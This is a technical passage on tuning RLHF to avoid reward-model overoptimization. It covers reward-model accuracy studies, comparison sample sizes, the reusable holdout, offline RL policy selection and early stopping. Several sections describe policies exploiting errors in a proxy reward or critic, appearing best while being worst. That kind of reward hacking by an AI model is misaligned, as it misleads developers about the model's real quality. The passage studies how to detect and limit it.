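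*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. The experiments trained T5 language models of three sizes to answer factual questions, using reward models saved at different stages of their own training. For factuality, these reward models' accuracy ranged from 64% to 77%. Other reward models judged the results, with accuracies of 78% for factuality, 71% for completeness and 70% for relevance, so they were hardly better than the best models being tested. Chance could also produce this pattern, because only one reward model is the most accurate, and if the scores are noisy, one of the many others will usually produce the highest-scoring policy.

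Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each pick preferred and rejected responses to the same 8,000 prompts. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of choices with DPO and collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting policies in Chatbot Arena. A reward model's accuracy on human preferences was the best single predictor of how well the policy trained on its choices did. The overall correlation between their benchmark and the Arena results was 0.77, but with nine reward models the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had compared many metrics before arriving at that figure.

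Other apparent signs of quality were misleading. Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, were negatively correlated with the results. A 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a policy rated 1204, while a 20-billion-parameter model from the same series produced one rated 1173, slightly below the policy's rating of 1178 before training.

Malik and colleagues found that how well a benchmark score predicts results depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Across 113 reward models, the average score on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of best-of-16 responses. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, mostly at β = 0.05. The weakest reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, and lowering β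 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap. Such reward models could still choose well in best-of-n, so one that trains a policy badly may still judge finished policies well.

Accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to discard poor reward models, and it is more informative for best-of-n than for PPO. None of these experiments shows that accuracy can replace directly comparing policies trained at different values of β.

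### How many comparisons a choice takes

Even a perfectly unbiased judge can mislead if it makes too few comparisons. Suppose that ten values of β produce equally good policies, and that human evaluators compare each policy with the reference model 200 times. If every true win rate is 50%, each measured win rate has a standard error of

√(0.5 · 0.5/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The largest of ten independent normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning setting will appear about 5.4 points better than it is. The expected exaggeration is 8.9 points with 100 settings, and 1.7 points with ten settings and 2,000 comparisons each.

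If the settings are equally good, choosing any of them does no harm, though the developer will overstate how much the policy improved. Noise also hides real differences. If one setting is 3 points better than the other nine, it ranks first only about 29% of the time with 200 comparisons per setting, and about 85% of the time with 2,000 per setting, or 20,000 in total.

Suppose the developer wants to tell apart just two settings, with win rates of 50% and 53% against the reference model. Using the usual 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of comparisons per setting is

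n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.50 · 0.50 + 0.53 · 0.47)/0.03² ≈ 4,350

Comparing each policy with the reference model takes 8,700 comparisons in total. Comparing the two policies directly takes far fewer, because the reference model's responses no longer take up half of every comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the better policy should win about 53% of the time, and distinguishing 53% from 50% takes about 2,200 comparisons.

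Frick and colleagues collected about 190 votes for each pair of models. With that many votes, a pair's win rate has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, too large to detect a 3-point difference. Combining each model's results against all 12 opponents, about 2,000 votes, narrowed the interval around its rating to roughly 10 rating points on either side. A 53% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 21 rating points, so the combined ratings could usually detect it.

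A language model can make thousands of comparisons cheaply, which reduces random error but not any bias the language model shares with the proxy. One reasonable approach is to use the language model to rule out clearly bad settings and save human comparisons for the two or three that remain.

### Separate test sets and the reusable holdout

The developer can choose the setting using one group of prompts and evaluators' votes, then estimate its quality on new prompts and votes. The new votes played no part in the choice, so noise that helped the setting win doesn't inflate the estimate. With 500 test comparisons, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points.

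This protection ends if the developer sees a disappointing test result, changes β and tests again on the same data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how large the resulting error can be in *The reusable holdout* (*Science*, 2015). They simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An imaginary analyst selected up to 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data, kept those that also seemed to predict it in the holdout data, and combined them into a classifier. The classifier's measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets.

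Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout. For each quantity that the analyst wants to check, it does the following:

1. Calculate the average on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds a little random noise, return the training average.
3. Otherwise return the holdout average with random noise added.

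The analyst learns little about any individual holdout example and so can't adapt the analysis to that example's quirks. The number of times Thresholdout can correct a misleading training result grows with the square of the holdout's size. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the limit for ordinary adaptive reuse grows only in proportion to the holdout's size.

The method works better with a fixed set of prompts and an automatic judge than with human votes. Each new policy produces new responses, so old votes don't apply and the developer has to collect new ones anyway. The method is also imprecise. The experiment used a threshold of 0.04 with 10,000 holdout examples, so a reported accuracy could be wrong by 4 points, which is more than the 3-point difference in the example above.

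Thresholdout is hardly necessary for a single comparison of ten settings, but it matters more for an internal benchmark that a team consults for months. Hardt (2015), a co-author, warned in a blog post about the method that such benchmarks can become unreliable when companies repeatedly use them to choose models and settings. Thresholdout guards against overfitting to the sample of prompts, but it doesn't help when the judge overrates the same responses as the proxy.

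### The same problem in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have studied how to choose a degree of pessimism without a trustworthy test. Their policies learn from logged data, such as records of a robot's movements, without acting in the world. Many methods include a pessimism setting, which controls how strongly the policy avoids actions that the data rarely cover. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) report in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that in most papers, researchers choose their settings by running the policies in the real environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

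In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tried to choose policy hyperparameters using only logged data. They trained 256 policies for each of several control tasks, using three algorithms. One imitated the logged actions, another imitated them but favoured actions with high estimated value, and the third only maximised the estimates of a learned critic, a network that predicts future reward. The critics overestimated nearly every policy's value, most of all for the third algorithm. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, that algorithm appeared to produce the best policies but actually produced the worst, which is the same failure as tuning β against the proxy.

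The estimates improved when Paine and colleagues froze each policy and trained a new critic for it on the same data. The new critic probably didn't repeat all the errors that the policy had learned to exploit. An RLHF developer could also freeze the policy and then train a new reward model. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that a new reward model fine-tuned from the same pretrained model would reveal less than half of the overestimate that a separately pretrained one reveals.

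Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that choosing the best policy from logged data can be as hard as measuring a policy's value. Their proof uses a selection method to measure an unknown value. The method chooses between two policies, one with a known reward of 5 and one whose value is unknown. If it picks the unknown policy, the next comparison uses a known reward of 7.5; otherwise it uses 2.5. Repeating this estimates the unknown value to any precision. A selection method that always worked with little data would therefore also make it possible to measure a policy's value with little data, but in the worst case that measurement needs a number of logged episodes that grows exponentially with their length.

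The researchers also tested selection methods on two Atari games. They trained policies with different degrees of pessimism and different numbers of training steps, and none of the methods they tried consistently did better than picking a policy at random.

Many selection methods also have settings that need tuning, which Zhang and Jiang (2021) call a chicken-and-egg situation in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of environment models and use its predictions and uncertainty to choose every setting. On standard simulated control tasks, these settings did about as well as those chosen by a method that tests policies in the environment. However, their logged data record what the environment did after each action, while preference data never record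 the true reward. An RLHF version would depend on disagreement between reward models, so it would miss the errors they share.

Unlike a roboticist with only logged data, RLHF developers can sample as many responses as they like from each candidate policy and show them to people before release. They lack only trustworthy judgements of those responses, and a few thousand comparisons can supply enough to choose between two settings. Adding more candidates makes the choice harder, however. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses how to choose among pretrained policies when trials are limited, and finds that regret tends to grow with the number of candidates.

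### Stopping when evaluations decline

A developer can also use a trusted judge during a single run and stop when the judge's scores begin to fall. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies training many models on shared computers end a run after two consecutive declines in its evaluation score and keep the best saved copy.

The tests used simulated workloads of 200 training jobs, most of them RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, quality rose and then fell, while in the rest it kept rising. The stopping rule caught 99.3% of the overoptimized runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Another rule, which waited for the training loss to level off, caught only 38.3% and wrongly stopped 24.7%, because the loss levels off in both kinds of run.

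Noise made the rule less reliable. When the noise in each evaluation had a standard deviation of 0.05, the rule caught 88.9% of the overoptimized runs and wrongly stopped 7.2% of the healthy ones. At 0.12, it caught 69.6% and wrongly stopped 14.0%. An evaluation with 200 human comparisons has a standard error of about 0.035, so the rule should work well with six such evaluations per run, or 1,200 comparisons in total.

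The simulated curves may be easier to classify than real ones. Each overoptimized run peaks once and then clearly declines, and the noise is independent across evaluations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say the main missing evidence is tests on real training records. The simulation also leaves out runs whose quality stays level for a long time. If quality is flat and the noise is independent, six evaluations contain two consecutive declines about 52% of the time. Stopping then does little harm if the run has reached its peak, but it loses any later gain if quality would have risen again. If the judge shares the proxy's errors, its scores may keep rising while the true reward falls, in which case the rule never stops the run.
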